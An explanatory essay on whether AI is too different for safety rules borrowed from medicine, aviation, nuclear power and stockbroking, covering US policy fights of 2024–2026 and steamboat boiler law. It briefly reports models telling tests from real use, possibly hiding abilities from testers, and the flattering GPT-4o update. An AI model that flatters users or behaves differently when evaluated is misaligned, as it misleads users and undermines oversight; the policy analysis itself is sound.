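# Is AI too different for other industries' safety rules? How to judge the claim

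## What is a safety regime, and what does it mean to call AI too different for one?

A safety regime is the set of laws, agencies, standards and routines that limit an industry's dangers. Governments built the regimes for medicines, airliners, nuclear reactors and stockbrokers over decades, often after disasters. Legislators and researchers have proposed borrowing from these regimes for AI. Many AI companies, investors and officials answer that AI is too different for the borrowed rules to work. This is the novelty claim, the claim that an industry is so different that another industry's safety regime does not fit it.

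The claim is hard to judge in general because a safety regime consists of separate rules, some of which may suit AI well and others badly.

Drugs, aircraft, reactors and broking are reasonable industries to compare with AI. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, scored US federal agencies on five traits that seemed relevant to regulating advanced AI, such as how many restrictions they impose and how heavily they fine large companies. The regulators of all four industries scored in the top five per cent, though the Environmental Protection Agency scored higher than all of them. Much of the scoring consists of counting words in regulations, so it can suggest which industries to study but can't show which of their rules would suit AI.

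### The parts of a safety regime

The strictest part of a safety regime is approval regulation, under which a company must test its product before release and a regulator can refuse it. Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, describe how this works for British medicines. A drug goes through at least three phases of trials, from a small group of healthy volunteers up to large numbers of patients, and generally advances only if it meets thresholds set beforehand. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency then decides whether the evidence is good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts that the United States made approval mandatory only after a 1937 medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. The thalidomide tragedy of 1957–61 prompted the country to require proof that drugs work as well.

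Certification is a formal finding that a design or operator meets a set standard. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) notes that aviation requires independent certification of each aircraft type, then continuing checks for as long as the aircraft flies. In practice, though, the US regulator delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' own staff. Some of the pressure for these rules came from the industry itself. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes would never reach their commercial potential unless the government made flying safer.

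Licensing applies to whoever runs a dangerous technology. A US company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to operate a reactor, and the people at the controls need their own licences. Nuclear power also provides the clearest example of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that regulators require one for building and running a nuclear plant, and proposes something similar for large AI training runs. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal to apply this principle to AI, called "affirmative safety", under which developers would have to demonstrate that certain risks stay below thresholds fixed in advance.

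The remaining parts mostly apply once a product is in use. Incident reporting is a duty or channel to report accidents and near misses to a body that studies them. Civil aviation makes these reports mandatory, and airlines and authorities share what they learn. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats this arrangement as a model for AI. Independent investigators look into crashes. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, establishes causes and makes recommendations but cannot write the rules or punish anyone.

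Monitoring a drug after it goes on sale picks up harms that trials were too small or too short to find. British doctors and patients report suspected side effects through the Yellow Card scheme. A black triangle on the packet marks a new drug that the regulator is watching closely, typically for five years. If a drug seems to have disproportionately many reports, the regulator can investigate and revoke its authorisation.

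Liability makes somebody pay for harm. US law requires reactor operators to carry insurance, and to contribute to a shared pool if an accident at any one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Finally, a self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry funds to set and enforce its rules, usually under a government agency. American stockbrokers answer to one called FINRA, which examines them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and approves its rules. The agency's oversight matters. *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, looked at medicines, food, finance, transport, energy and communications in the UK and found no sector where voluntary agreement among companies counted as enough.

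### Working assumptions

A rule works only if certain facts, its working assumptions, are true. A drug trial protects patients because the pill in the pharmacy is the same as the pill in the trial. If manufacturers changed their pills every two weeks, doctors could learn very little from last year's trial. Each part of a safety regime has such assumptions, and people in the industry rarely state them because they are obviously true there.

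| Part of the regime | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Approval before sale | The tested product is the one people get, and the tests predict what happens in use |
| Certification | Engineers can write down beforehand what a safe design must do |
| Licensing of operators | A known and fairly small set of people or firms runs the dangerous thing |
| Safety case | The maker understands the system well enough to argue about how it could fail |
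| Incident reporting and investigation | Somebody notices the failure, and an investigator can trace its cause |
| Monitoring after sale | News of harm reaches someone who can withdraw the product |
| Liability | A court can connect the harm to a party that is able to pay |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Firms cannot do business outside it, and an agency keeps it honest |

### What a frontier model is

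Whether these assumptions hold for AI depends on how companies make and sell it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write, program, analyse images and carry out tasks on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes how developers build one. They first collect and clean a vast amount of data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers, and alternate this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

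Customers usually see a larger system than the model alone. GPT-5 was a model, while ChatGPT is a product that puts several models in a chat window and adds web access, content filters and links to other applications.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before it launches a model. Staff run automated tests of ability and behaviour, experts spend time talking to the model, and poor results on safety tests can block a launch. If a model may be at the frontier, staff also check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A small share of users then tries the new version before everyone else gets it.

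AI companies often release a model in steps. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to a limited set of organisations because it judged that the model's hacking ability had reached its own "Critical" threshold, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Paying subscribers and outside developers were to get access next. Developers reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface or, as Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported, through Amazon's cloud. They build their own products on OpenAI's models, from customer-service chatbots to language-learning apps, and Apple passes some Siri requests to ChatGPT.

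Other developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Nobody can recall these once they are out.

### The novelty claim as an argument

With these facts in hand, the novelty claim can take a form that is possible to check:

1. A safety rule works in its home industry because certain working assumptions hold there.
2. Those assumptions do not hold for AI.
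3. So the rule would fail if a government applied it to AI.
4. So AI should be exempt from the rule.

The claim that the assumptions do not hold is often partly right. Davies and Smakman list features of AI that make it hard to regulate, and several match the table above. Supply chains are complex, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a harm. Systems change after release. Even their makers struggle to explain how they reach a decision, which makes a safety case harder to write. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* adds that rapid change makes an audit before release "a moving target", and that experts disagree more about what to measure in an AI model than in a drug trial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict risk in the real world, and that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

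That last finding has a precedent in the car industry, though it looks like the best candidate for something new, since no drug behaves differently because it is in a trial. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to behave differently in emissions tests, and European regulators responded by adding tests on the road. Davies and Smakman say that complexity, opacity and the other features on their list "are not unique to AI", and that other industries with these features have regulators.

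An assumption may also fail only partly. Tests that predict risk poorly still provide some information about it, and a regulator may be better off with them than without them.

Even if the rule would fail for AI, it does not follow that AI should be exempt. The rule could be dropped (exemption), changed to work under the new conditions (adaptation), or replaced with another that protects as well (replacement). Exemption is justified only if no changed or substitute rule would give protection worth its cost. People who make the novelty claim have to argue for this separately, because evidence that AI is unusual does not establish it.

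Exemption is right when the danger behind a rule is missing. Drug makers must keep injections sterile, for example, but nobody would impose that rule on software. If the danger is present and only the method of control fails, the public is left without protection it needs. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected on similar grounds to the idea that regulation must wait because AI is novel and complex. It argued that governments already manage uncertain risks from existing technologies and are not starting from nothing. A claim that AI is different, whether sound or self-serving, does not by itself justify an exemption if the danger remains.

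### One rule, three answers

A rule that every change to a product needs fresh approval depends on changes being rare enough for a regulator to examine each one before customers get it. That may not be true of an AI model that its maker updates every few weeks.

For AI this is false. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for autumn 2026 list GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, GPT-6 for ordinary chats on 7 October, a faster GPT-6 Pro on 16 October and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. A regulator that took thirty days over each would have been reviewing four at once by the middle of October. Many changes would also be too minor to justify a review. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include a new flagship model in July 2026, but also a March update that mainly improved the tone of follow-ups and cut down on teasers like "You'll never believe".

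Exemption would mean that once a model had passed, its maker could change it freely. This can be risky, as it was in April 2025 when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's automated tests had mostly looked good and the trial users had liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery and went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout, and later wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". An outside regulator with the same tests might well have missed the problem too. Still, the episode suggests that updates to existing models need checking as well.

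US drug law offers a pattern for adapting safety rules to AI, because it does not require new approval for every change to a drug. Under eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, a section of the federal regulations on new drug applications, the manufacturer sorts changes by their potential for harm. A new formulation generally needs approval before sale. For a moderate change, the manufacturer notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start selling after thirty days, unless the agency replies that the change needs approval or that information is missing. A manufacturer that removes an ingredient affecting only the drug's colour describes this in an annual report. The FDA explained in 1999 that it treats changes differently because some have a significant potential to affect safety or effectiveness and others have very little. A manufacturer can also get a test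 protocol approved ahead of time, and changes that follow it may then move to a lighter category. The FDA has since developed a version of this for AI in medical devices.

Reactor operators have similar freedom. According to eCFR, they may alter a plant without a licence amendment unless the change meets any of the listed risk criteria, such as causing more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident.

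For frontier models, the major category might include a new pre-training run or any update that removes a safeguard. Further post-training might require notice, and changes of tone might require an entry in a periodic report. With agreed tests in place, a developer could ship a routine update on the day it passed. The GPT-4o case shows a weakness in this scheme. OpenAI had expected that update to be fairly subtle and would presumably have filed it as minor. It later thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to cause the flattery. An adapted rule would have to sort updates by how the finished model behaves, and the regulator would need the FDA's power to move an update into a stricter category.

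Replacement would protect users by means other than approving changes. A law could require developers to release each update to a small group first, watch for problems, report what they find and keep the previous version ready to restore. OpenAI already does some of this by choice. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

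Whether this protects as well as approval depends on the harm. A few days of flattery may be tolerable, but a few days of useful help with a biological weapon would not be. The substitute also works only if the developer can withdraw the model. OpenAI could do that with o4-mini but not with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released two months later, so any check on a model like that has to come before release.

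## Who says AI is too different, and on what grounds?

Most people who say AI is too different for other industries' safety rules object to one borrowed rule, usually approval before release. Few want AI to have no safety rules. Some of their reasons are about the technology. They say that it has no fixed purpose, that tests do not predict its behaviour, that it changes constantly, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model. Other reasons are about what a rule would do to innovation, free speech, small firms or the American lead over China. Several of these people have changed position since 2023, so the date of each statement matters.

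### The case against SB 1047

The industry developed much of its case in 2024, when California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care and caused a catastrophe. Developers would not have needed a regulator's approval to release a model.

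OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups opposed the bill anyway. Many opponents argued that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Governments regulate dialysis machines and bombs. If they regulated motors instead, motor manufacturers would be responsible for uses they could neither foresee nor prevent. This general-purpose argument is strong for harms that depend on where a model is used, such as a wrong diagnosis in a hospital. It is weaker for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because that danger exists whatever product the model is in.

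The objection was stronger for models whose weights are openly published. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that developers would stop publishing their models if they had to be able to shut them down and might be liable for what strangers did with them. She said universities and small companies, which depend on published models, would lose the most. By the time Li wrote, the bill's author had limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but the worry about liability remained. OpenAI mainly objected to a state setting the rules. It wanted Congress to deal with dangers to national security, and warned that a state law could drive engineers out of California.

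Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had mixed views on the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote two public letters about it and explained his doubts more fully in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. If it fixed a rigid list of requirements for future models, requirements that mattered very little could take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while the list missed some of the biggest risks. Such a list is harder to correct in a law than in a company's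 policy, because a legislature may need years to amend it.

That is probably the best version of the argument from constant change. It is about how fast people's knowledge of the danger changes, so it would still apply if developers released models less often. Amodei concluded at the time that governments should start with transparency. Developers would publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, and legislators would learn from these what to regulate. Anthropic later supported laws of this kind in California, New York and Illinois.

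### "A different class of technology"

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a broader version of the claim in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (May 2026). He objected to "retrofitting frameworks designed for a different class of technology". Regulators of consumer products specify what a product can do, test it and certify it. Stoica says the European Union's AI Act follows this pattern, since the developer of a "high-risk" system must show that it is accurate and robust for a predefined purpose.

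An AI agent has no such purpose. It may get any task, use any tool and work in any setting. A complete test would have to cover all of these, including tools that don't exist yet. Stoica thinks such a test is practically impossible, and that AI systems are becoming as hard to predict as people. He therefore wants governments to treat AI more as they treat people. Anyone could commit a crime, but the law punishes those who do rather than locking everyone up as a precaution.

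The argument about testing is better than the comparison with prison. A test before release is more like a driving test than a jail sentence. Stoica's own examples of activities that governments regulate in the right way include driving and medicine, and both require people to qualify before they start. Punishment afterwards also does little about harm so large that nobody could pay for the damage.

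His proposal is milder than his headline. He would keep tests before release as a baseline. Independent assessors would then watch how systems behave in use, duties would grow with a system's autonomy and reach, and companies that reported and fixed problems in good faith would get legal protection. Stoica calls this an "AI Safety Management System". Airlines have run safety management systems for years, and aviation regulators require them. So although he asks for policy "from the ground up", most of what he describes adapts rules that other industries already follow. Stoica also has a commercial interest. He is co-founder and executive chairman of Arena, which ranks AI models by how people rate them in use, and a law requiring continuous evaluation would presumably bring it customers.

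### Speed, speech, small firms and China

People on both sides cite how fast AI is developing. Opponents of regulatory approval say that a slow regulator would hold up a fast industry. Amodei argues that legislators should act sooner, because AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to pass a law.

The free-speech ground applies mainly in the United States, where courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires official permission to publish. In its strongest form, the argument is that publishing a model's parameters is speech, so a licence to release an open-weight model is a licence to speak. Drug makers and airlines could not make that argument about their products. There is some precedent in the case of the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who sued over the licence he needed to publish encryption code. A federal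 appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing rule violated the First Amendment, but the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2025 the chatbot company Character Technologies tried a related defence against a product-liability suit over a teenager's suicide. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The question is still open, and it matters more for rules about publishing than for rules such as a duty to report accidents.

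David Sacks, a venture capitalist, has been the most prominent advocate for small firms. He was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and still co-chairs the president's science and technology council. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his 30 November post, which called audits and risk assessments "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A company with one family of models can spread those costs over an enormous number of customers, but a business that trains dozens of small custom models for its own use can't. VandeHei and Allen add the usual reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and alter them.

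The argument about China holds that an American rule binds only American developers. If the rule slows them down and developers elsewhere carry on, the danger remains and the United States loses its lead. This argument has little to do with how AI differs from drugs or aircraft, but in 2026 it influenced the president more than any other. Stoica makes it too, though he thinks clear rules could also help American companies by making people trust their products. A later section covers how far foreign competition weakens the case for supervising firms.

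### "Just like an FDA drug"

The Trump administration had been firmly against AI regulation until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview proved very good at finding security flaws in software. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the White House was considering an executive order on such models. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quoted him as saying that they would go through a process and be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

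Others in the administration disliked the comparison. Sacks told Fox Business that the real problem was Chinese and other models, which he said would gain advanced hacking abilities within six months. He wanted the government to strengthen American computer systems and leave American developers alone. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down Hassett's remark inside the administration. This account comes from Görgen (2026), *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, a critical commentary by a Brazilian policy adviser that draws on the American press.

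The draft order was very different from drug approval. Developers who chose to take part would give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch. Under one clause, the order could not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, would test the models in secret. Görgen contrasts this with the FDA, a civilian agency that consults the public on its rules and has to defend its decisions in court. Sacks was still dissatisfied and told a senior official he feared the voluntary reviews would one day become mandatory.

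Trump was due to sign on 21 May in front of the heads of the leading AI companies. He called off the ceremony a few hours before, after speaking to Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to the Washington Post, cited by Görgen. Musk owns an AI developer, xAI, and Zuckerberg's company, Meta, had championed open-weight models. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026).

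On 2 June he signed an order in private. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, described it as a scaled-back version of the draft, while Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found the text nearly identical to the leaked one. The clearest change was the time for review, which fell from 90 days to 30. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the National Security Agency decide which models are covered, based on their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) repeats that nothing here authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

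Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, with no established rules or procedure to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted. It released the model to the public after the Commerce Department had tested it.

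Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, told the Financial Times on 3 July, two days after Anthropic's models came back, that "There will not be an FDA for AI" (quoted in PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). Krishnan thought a central agency would slow AI progress because developers would need lawyers before they could release anything. By then, two of the leading American developers had already needed the government's consent to put a model on general sale. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice. The administration had rejected the drug regime as too burdensome, but ended up with a power to stop releases without the published standard and deadline that a drug company can count on.

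### Aviation, stockbroking and the atom

In the same weeks, the heads of three leading developers called for AI rules based on those in other industries. Amodei's June essay compares AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block or reverse a release.

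He limits this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. This partly answers Stoica, because a tester who only needs to know whether a model can help with a biological weapon does not have to foresee everything else people might do with it. But the model might still hide the ability, or users might find ways to draw it out later.

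In the same essay, Amodei asks for looser rules on drugs that scientists develop with AI. He expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, and better ones. Getting a candidate through the regulatory process in the United States and Europe typically takes seven to eight years, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work and that many of those that do have serious safety problems. If AI made drugs more effective and predictable, these assumptions would be too pessimistic, and regulators would have more candidates than they could handle. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulation in place of some animal tests, or computer-generated comparison groups in place of some trial patients.

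Amodei is thus making his own novelty claim about medicine. The two requests are consistent, because he thinks that AI models bring new dangers that arrive quickly, while AI-designed drugs bring mostly benefits that old rules would delay. But the second request is based on a forecast, and he offers no trial results to show that such drugs are safer. The parts of his proposal that depend on the new methods first being shown to work are easier to defend than his call for agencies to be less sceptical in general.

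Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published a plan in July that takes stockbroking as its model. As Axios describes it, the industry would pay for a standards body similar to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The government would oversee the body, and most of its board members would be independent. Developers would at first submit their frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models, including open-weight and foreign ones, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. Hassabis warned that within 18 months dangerous abilities could be available in open models beyond any government's control. During the voluntary phase, the body would lack FINRA's main source of power, which is that stockbrokers have to join.

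Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used nuclear power as his model. In the Financial Times, he called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The United States would lead an international forum that certified countries, companies and safety standards, and countries and companies that wanted access to frontier models and markets would have to comply. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares the three plans. They differ mainly on who makes the final decision, and only Amodei's would give a federal agency the power from the first day to block a release.

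Altman's position has moved more than the others'. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to take licences away. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that a heavy-handed system of prior approval, like Europe's, would be "disastrous". OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal law fell between these two positions. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it clause by clause. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal testing body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. But it could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

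Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, also found that much of the plan depended on tools that do not exist. There is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI). OpenAI nevertheless wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warned that if Congress did that first, it would remove existing rules years before the federal ones could work. The lack of a method also affects Amodei's plan, because loss of control is one of his four dangers.

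### From the September accord to the calls of 30 November

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction. Musk had praised Hassabis's plan in July, two months after the phone calls that preceded the postponed order.

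Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down whenever they liked. He wrote that they should stop asking for a waiver from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process to replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). His preference for liability seems inconsistent with the claim that AI is too different for existing rules, since product liability is an old body of law that covers ladders and lawnmowers. Constantin points out that the European Union will apply strict product liability to software from 9 December.

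On 29 September Trump and the leaders of the main companies signed an accord at the White House. The signers included Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. No outside body can penalise a signer that stops. Self-regulation works in stockbroking because a government agency oversees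 the industry's own body.

Two months later the companies asked for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out principles for a law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-level access, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and slower progress at the frontier. For the speed limit, Amodei suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government be able to block training as well as releases. Parts of this go beyond the aviation regime he had borrowed in June. Aviation regulators certify a new aircraft before it carries passengers, but they don't tell manufacturers how soon they may start designing another.

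The same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. This is closer to the licensing Altman favoured in 2023 than to his 2025 testimony, although the limits would evolve over time. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, dismissed the statement as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's September essay without a new law.

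Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Amodei had acknowledged in September that people accuse Anthropic of this. The charge seems plausible, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already employ the lawyers and security staff that a certification process would require. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shared Sacks's distrust, noting that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself and blamed the danger on a race between "unencumbered" companies, so he wants nearly the opposite remedy from Sacks.

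Some opponents of the rules also stand to gain. Görgen observed that Musk's company would benefit from the collapse of the May order, and venture capitalists have money in the startups that Sacks wants to protect. Khan offers a more useful way to check the charge than comparing motives. OpenAI promised that its proposal would spare small firms by covering only the most capable models, but any startup trying to reach the frontier would still have to go through the audits and evaluations. Whether that requirement keeps competitors out depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the tests, and OpenAI's proposal settled neither.

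## Did steamboats and deep-sea submersibles deserve exemption from ordinary safety rules?

American steamboats in the 1830s and OceanGate's submersible *Titan* in the 2010s were both new enough that existing safety checks did not fit them well. Congress barely regulated steamboats for decades, and OceanGate exempted itself. In both cases, novelty was a reason for different or additional checks, and people died for lack of them. Congress has openly exempted commercial human spaceflight, and it is too early to say how that will turn out.

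### Steamboats

Steamboats spread across American rivers after Robert Fulton's *Clermont* steamed up the Hudson in 1807. On the Mississippi and the Ohio, builders used high-pressure engines, which were crude but suited a region with plenty of fuel and few skilled mechanics. A typical boat had up to seven boilers, each about ten metres long. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) points out that owners could hire experienced river pilots but had no similar supply of steam engineers. Some engineers trained for only three months.

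Nobody knew for certain why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen blew up. Another was that water pumped into a hot, nearly dry boiler flashed into steam. Many people blamed racing captains and drunken engineers. Rivermen did know that explosions tended to follow low water in the boiler, and most happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. If the crew kept the fires burning to save time, the water level fell and the exposed metal grew hot and weak.

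The existing rules for steamboats were weak. An injured passenger could sue for negligence, but few did, partly because many owners had no money to pay. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826, and several other states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws "virtually ineffective" because they applied only to travel within a state.

Congress could have filled the gap much earlier than it did. In 1824, after an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people, a House bill proposed an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers. An 1832 bill would have paid for federal inspections and targeted the most common danger by forbidding crews to build up steam at a landing without enough water in the boiler. Neither bill passed. Opponents of regulation, mostly Democrats, appealed to constitutional property rights, and many Americans thought owners' self-interest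 was protection enough.

Congress did pay for research. After the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people, the Treasury gave money to the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, in what historians consider the first federal grant for science. Between 1831 and 1836 the institute's team ran experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved both popular theories by showing that water did not turn into explosive gas and that adding water to a hot, dry boiler lowered the pressure. Few people on the rivers heard about this, because the institute published the report only in its own journal and in 500 separate copies. A government report with long extracts came out in 1849, in 10,000 copies.

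The first federal safety law followed another disaster. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. In July Congress passed an Act requiring local judges to appoint inspectors, who would check boilers twice a year for a five-dollar fee from the owner. The Act did not define a safe boiler. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, adds that people who understood steamboats tended to have invested in them, which disqualified them as inspectors. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but this made little difference because few people sued.

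The Act of 1852 was much more specific. It passed 33 days after the *Henry Clay* caught fire while racing a rival down the Hudson. The boat was carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. The Act required inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Boats needed an adequate water supply to the boilers and a safety valve in a locked case, so that the crew could not tamper with it. Pilots and engineers needed licences.

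East coast owners tended to oppose the law, while western owners wanted government inspectors if the government paid for them. Western owners also pushed for licensing and got Congress to drop the presumption of negligence. Some engineers rebelled against the Evans Patent Safety Guard, a device that the Treasury introduced under the Act. They may have been right, since *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the device as a failure of "scientific technology".

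### How much the law helped

Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people travelled on the western rivers and how many died in explosions. Their yearly rates imply these totals:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38, before the first Act | 63 | 735 | 246 |
| 1839–46, after it | 67 | 502 | 71 |
| 1845–52, before the second Act | 103 | 1,191 | 99 |
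| 1853–60, after it | 47 | 578 | 28 |

The death rate fell by about 70 per cent after each Act, the weak one of 1838 and the strict one of 1852. These falls alone don't show that the laws worked, because travel was already getting safer as builders and crews learned their trade. Once Langlois and colleagues allowed for this trend, they found a detectable effect from the 1852 Act but not from the 1838 Act. Their model implies about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860 if the earlier trend had continued, but only 47 occurred. On these figures, roughly two-thirds of the fall in the explosion rate came from a break around 1852 and the rest from the older trend.

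Some of that break may have had other causes. In the years just before 1852, many boats got better water gauges, stronger boiler ends, and a separate pump that kept feeding the boilers while the boat was stopped. Moving the break to other years showed no effect for 1848 or 1850 and weaker effects for 1854 and 1856. This suggests that the law mattered, but 36 years of data are too few to settle the matter. The gap between the forecast and what happened shrank from more than four to one in 1853 to less than two to one in 1860, so the law may mainly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway, though that would still have saved hundreds of lives.

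The pressure test was cheap compared with what it prevented, though opponents of regulation could fairly say that steamboats were not out of control. Around 1850, boiler explosions killed people at roughly the same rate per mile as American cars did in the 1940s. The steamboat figures leave out fires and collisions, and the car figures count vehicle miles.

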